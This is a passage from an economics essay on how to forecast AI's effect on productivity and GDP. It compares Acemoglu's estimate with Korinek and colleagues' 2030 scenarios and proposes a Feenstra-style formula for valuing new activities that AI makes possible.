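A forecaster can partly fix this by remeasuring spending every year. Once the manager is paying $12,000 a month for AI reviews, those reviews have a share of the economy. If their price halves, the formula includes the $6,000 monthly saving. Updating the shares captures everything except the gain from the activity's arrival.

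Acemoglu knows that the sum is incomplete, and says that new tasks could be worth more than all the savings on old ones. By new tasks, Acemoglu mainly means new labour tasks, such as an electrician tracing a rare fault with advice from an AI system, or a teacher working out which pupils are stuck on which part of a lesson. The article gives three reasons for leaving them out:

- They are hard to measure, and the studies it relies on don't cover them.
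- The industry is not trying to create them. Its priorities are automation and making money from personal data.
- The better outcomes may need new institutions and regulations, which take time.

Two critics attacked Acemoglu's forecast in 2024. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but dismisses the most important parts in a sentence or two each. These include faster science and the improvement of work that machines already do. Tabarrok credits such improvement, through electricity, machine tools and cheap steel, with most of the growth of the second industrial revolution. He also objects to holding the abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fixed for ten years, and asks how many 2018 lists of jobs exposed to AI would have included graphic design. The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, agrees that leaving out new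 tasks more or less assumes the conclusion.

Tabarrok and Smith are right that leaving something out of a sum amounts to estimating it at zero. Acemoglu's first reason explains why nobody has a good estimate, but it doesn't make zero the best guess. However, neither Tabarrok nor Smith offers another estimate, which weakens their case.

On the second reason, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Smith talks to many AI engineers and founders, and can't remember any of them discussing new jobs for people, only replacing old ones. Smith expects that to change when somebody finds the right business model, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors, whereas Acemoglu does not expect it within ten years. Korinek and colleagues report that people hand over a whole task in about half of conversations in Claude's chat app and about three-quarters of use through the developer interface.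 These records don't settle the question, because people can hand over a whole task either to automate existing work or to get something new done, as when an engineer has an AI agent do a rewrite that the firm would never have paid for.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model the American economy under three sets of assumptions about AI. They do not say how likely each set is, so their results are not forecasts. In the model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which 62% of American workers hold.

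| | Acemoglu, ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving on each task | 27% of labour costs | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New labour tasks per automated task | Left out | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | 0.93% to 1.56% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
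| Growth of GDP in the year to 2030 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is roughly Acemoglu's forecast arriving a few years early. For the substantial one, Korinek and colleagues work through Hulten's theorem:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032.

Labour receives 0.6 of income, AI can affect 0.30 of labour's work, and people use it on 0.40 of that. Multiplying these shares by 0.45, which is the 36% saving on a logarithmic scale, gives a rise in TFP of about 3%. The exact solution is 2.9%, and the 3.1% in the table also includes a small gain from faster research. GDP rises by more than twice as much because the model's firms add 13.8% to their buildings, machines and computers. As Acemoglu points out, people have to consume less in the meantime to fund such investment, so the GDP figure exaggerates how much better off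 they are.

All three scenarios leave out new activities, although two include new labour tasks. In the substantial scenario, one new task for people appears for every four that AI automates. Korinek and colleagues keep the total range of tasks fixed, so each new task replaces an old one that machines were doing. The new tasks give people work but add no variety to what the economy produces, and the gain in TFP does not depend on the number of new tasks.

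Under the paper's approximate formulas, doubling the number of new labour tasks in the substantial scenario raises the gain in the average wage from about 2.4% to about 3.4%, but cuts the gain in GDP from about 9% to about 7%. (The full simulation gives a GDP gain of 8.3% before the doubling.) The GDP gain shrinks because firms leave more work with people and install fewer machines. In Acemoglu's model, by contrast, a new task extends the range of things the economy can do and can raise output a great deal. Two models that both include "new tasks" can therefore give different answers about whether those tasks make a country richer.

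The model also leaves out the value of AI that people use at home, which Korinek and colleagues say "lies largely outside GDP". It excludes improvements to tasks that machines were already doing before 2024, so a better fraud detector or search engine adds nothing. Tabarrok made the same complaint about Acemoglu. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and call the second potentially important.

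They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents estimated how soon AI will do various jobs as well as a professional, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. No question covered what people might do with AI that nobody does now, so the survey doesn't show what the public thinks about new activities.

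### Adding new activities to the sum

Trade economists have a way to value new products. When a country begins importing a kind of cheese it has never had, shoppers gain even if no existing price changes. Robert Feenstra showed in 1994 how to measure this gain from the share of spending that goes to the new product once it is on sale, *s*, and the elasticity of substitution between products, ε.

The formula comes from a standard price index. If ε is the same between every pair of products, the cost of living is

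*P* = (Σ *b* × *p*^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)),

where *p* is the price of each product and *b* reflects how much people like it. A new product adds a term to the sum. After it arrives, the old products make up a share 1 − *s* of the new sum, which is also their share of spending. The cost of living therefore falls by the factor (1 − *s*)^(1/(ε − 1)), and on a logarithmic scale

gain = −ln(1 − *s*) / (ε − 1).

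The same formula can value new activities. Suppose 2% of all spending in some future year goes to things nobody did before AI. If ε is 3, the gain is 0.0202 / 2, or about 1.0%. If ε is 5, it is 0.0202 / 4, or about 0.5%. The gain is smaller when ε is higher because people who can easily swap one thing for another benefit less from a new one.

| Share of spending on new activities | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 3, straight-line demand | ε = 5, straight-line demand |
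|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.33% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The last two columns show how much the estimated gain depends on the shape of the demand curve. Feenstra's formula assumes that a few people would buy the new thing at any price, and it includes their gain. If demand instead follows a straight line from the current price up to the price at which nobody buys, the gain is *s* / 2ε, which is between a third and two-fifths of the gain from Feenstra's formula. Hausman faced the same problem with breakfast cereal.

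The calculation also assumes that the prices and quality of everything else stay the same and that no old products disappear. If old products that took 1% of spending vanish as new ones that take 2% arrive, the gain with ε at 3 is about 0.5% instead of 1.0%. It assumes that buyers judge the new activities correctly and that the activities harm nobody else, though some, such as cyberattacks, do. The forecaster also has to separate spending on new activities from spending on old ones. Including AI translation of routine letters in *s* would count its value twice, because Hulten's theorem already covers it.

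The elasticity, ε, is the least certain number, and nobody has estimated it for AI. A Cadillac task is, almost by definition, a close substitute for something ordinary. If most new activities are like that and ε is 11, 2% of spending brings a gain of only 0.2%. If most are more like a lawyer for a tenant who would otherwise have had none, ε could be below 3.

Even so, the illustration's gain of 1.0% is larger than Acemoglu's whole forecast and about a third of the TFP gain in the substantial scenario, so leaving out new activities could matter a lot to a cautious forecast and much less to a bold one. New activities alone would need about 6% of spending to match the substantial scenario's 3.1% if ε is 3, and about 12% if ε is 5. In an economy of some $30 trillion, 6% is $1.8 trillion a year. By Acemoglu's count, the worldwide revenue of Google, Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Twitter in 2022 came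 to 1.64% of American GDP. New activities could reach that size within a few years, but reaching almost four times that size by 2030 would be extraordinary.

### What holds the gains back

Estimates from Hulten's theorem use each activity's starting share of spending. They are too low for new activities, whose share starts at zero and grows, and too high when a task people can't do without becomes very cheap, because its share then shrinks, as happened with electric light.

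The economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios, explains this with "weak links". If most tasks in production are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a lack of another, output depends on whichever tasks improve least. Korinek and colleagues build this in by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.5. Under their formula, if AI did all cognitive work in the United States perfectly and at no cost, TFP would rise about 2.6-fold. Hulten's formula would put no limit on the gain.

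New activities also have weak links. An AI system can review all 60,000 of a call centre's calls in a month, but the reviews do no good until somebody acts on them. If a supervisor took one minute to read each report, the reading alone would occupy six people full time. The centre would do better to have the system pick out the worst few hundred calls, and the value of the reviews would then depend on how many faults staff can correct. Among programmers, Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity between AI's output and the human effort that follows at 0.25, even lower than 0.5.

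Human attention also limits demand. A household can use only so many apps, and a person who spends another hour a day with a chatbot must take it from something else. New apps have increased since mid-2025, but their total use has not. Limited attention would explain this, but poor quality would explain it equally well. Attention matters less for activities such as checking every payment for fraud or every bridge sensor for signs of strain, because people hear about these only when something is wrong.

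Some new activities will also have to wait until organisations change. A hospital that had AI examine every patient's records every night would need doctors to follow up the warnings, a rule about who is responsible for a missed one, and a way to pay for the extra visits. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric motors. Korinek and colleagues suppose that by 2030 people will do between 20% and 60% of the affected work with AI, and they justify the lower end partly by how slowly earlier technologies spread.

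GDP also misses some of the gain. American users would want an estimated $172 billion a year to give up their AI tools, more than half a percent of GDP, but GDP counts only what they and advertisers pay for them. A family that uses a free chatbot to challenge a hospital bill may even lower GDP if the hospital earns less. A forecast that gets GDP right could therefore still underestimate how much people benefit. It could also overestimate the benefit, since GDP counts every dollar that firms spend on AI-written job applications and on the software that reads them.

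### Faster research

New ideas are the most plausible way around these limits, because a better battery or drug raises what everybody can do, year after year. AI could raise growth by doing research that nobody had the time or money for. Acemoglu leaves this out because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. That now looks doubtful for mathematics, where Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and Lean's community certified the proof in November 2026, but theorems take a long time to affect GDP, if they ever do.

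Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Research is a fixed share of GDP in the model, about 4% by 2030, so AI increases research only by making the whole economy richer. A third more GDP means a third more research, which speeds up the growth of ideas from 1.67% a year to 2.02%. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so if research stayed at the higher level forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10% larger, after decades.

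This result depends on the model's assumption that new ideas make people more productive but don't make AI better. AI that improves AI can therefore appear only as a larger assumed saving on each task. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate is probably a lower bound. Economists disagree about how much the missing feedback matters, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) sets out the dispute. In Jones's work, the parts of research that are hard to automate, such as running a clinical trial, hold back the rest. In a 2026 model, Davidson, Korinek and colleagues find that growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. Jones and Korinek, the two senior economists behind the September scenarios, have therefore published on different sides of the question.

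Part of the dispute depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody knows well. Suppose AI makes half of all research tasks 100 times cheaper. If the elasticity is 1, as in Bazzichi and colleagues' model, the same budget buys ten times as much research. If it is 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues assume for the whole economy, the budget buys only 3.3 times as much, and even with free AI it would buy at most four times as much.

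The direction of research matters as well as the amount. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, companies choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easy and brings small improvements, and combining distant ideas, which is risky and brings large improvements. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first companies become bolder. But AI also helps their rivals, and each invention earns money only until a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, once AI does more than a certain share of the research tasks, companies go back to small, safe improvements because a bold invention would be replaced before it earned enough to justify the risk. Total knowledge may still grow faster, since there are more inventions. Bazzichi and colleagues do not test this theoretical result on data.

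Two studies bear on whether AI leads to new activities. Hao and colleagues (2026) examined papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. That looks like more of the same work, perhaps because AI does best where there is already plenty of data. The difference in output may also reflect productive scientists adopting AI sooner. Hill and Stein (2026) found the opposite after the release of AlphaFold. Basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already available. In that field, at least, AI drew scientists towards questions that few people had been working on, probably because it supplied information they had needed to study them.

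### What each view predicts

The disagreement about new activities is partly about the future, so we should be able to say in advance what would count as evidence. The table compares three possibilities, including one in which AI creates many new activities but most are Cadillac tasks.

| | AI mostly takes over existing work | AI mostly creates valuable new activities | AI mostly creates Cadillac tasks |
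|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on AI | Stays below the wages that AI saves | Can grow far beyond the wages saved | Grows while budgets are loose, then shrinks |
| Demand for computing | Levels off once AI does most of the work it can take over | Keeps growing as prices fall | Grows as prices fall, and drops if they rise |
| GDP | Rises by the savings and the investment that follows | Rises by more, though free uses hardly show | Hardly rises |
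| Jobs | Fall in the occupations that AI affects | Change little, unless people do part of the new work | Change little |

The reasoning behind the first row is that a firm using AI only to replace staff won't knowingly pay more for it than the staff cost. In the substantial scenario, machines take over work that had paid wages worth 5.4% of GDP, and do it at a cost of about 3.4% of GDP. If businesses spend much more on AI than they save on wages, they must be getting something besides replacement labour or wasting money.

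No one has published a national figure for the wages that AI has saved, so the evidence so far comes from single firms. The company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by the spring of 2026. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented but reasonable figure), the firm would recover that spending by employing about one developer fewer in every eighteen. Pull requests per engineer doubled, so the firm could plausibly have cut far more developers than that, and substitution alone would more than justify the spending. Comparing AI spending with saved wages also fails for private use. Someone who pays $20 a month to avoid writing letters saves no wages, even though the AI is taking over existing work.

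Demand for computing has risen sharply. The capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and weekly traffic on one marketplace grew more than 13,000-fold between February 2024 and October 2026. At this stage, either new activities or AI taking over existing work would produce such growth. Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 readings suggest that AI does about 1.4% of the work people are paid for, so existing work could absorb much more computing. Demand for computing will become a useful test of whether AI is creating new activities when there is enough capacity to do most existing office work, which could be as early as 2027 on Li and Bye's projections. If buyers are still short of computing then, either new activities are absorbing it or AI still can't do much of the existing work.

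For some time, GDP will be a poor guide to which of the three scenarios is happening. They are built to be identical in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. A 1% gain from new activities, spread over five years, would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, less than many routine revisions to the figures. Growth of 5% in 2030 would show that AI was having a large effect, but not whether it came from existing work or new activities.

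So far, the evidence on jobs best fits the modest scenario, in which cognitive employment is only 0.5% lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, a change too small to notice. In the substantial scenario it falls by 3.9%, while wages in other occupations end up 5.9% higher than they would have been without AI. Danish records showed no measurable effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have been falling behind, which could be an early sign of substitution. Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three scenarios can yet be ruled out, because one would expect small effects today from either a minor technology or the beginning of a major one.

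Job titles could eventually give a clearer answer. If new labour tasks are growing around AI, people will describe their jobs in words new to the Census Bureau. But the Bureau's index of job titles lags behind the labour market, so titles that appear in 2026 may not enter it until the 2030s.
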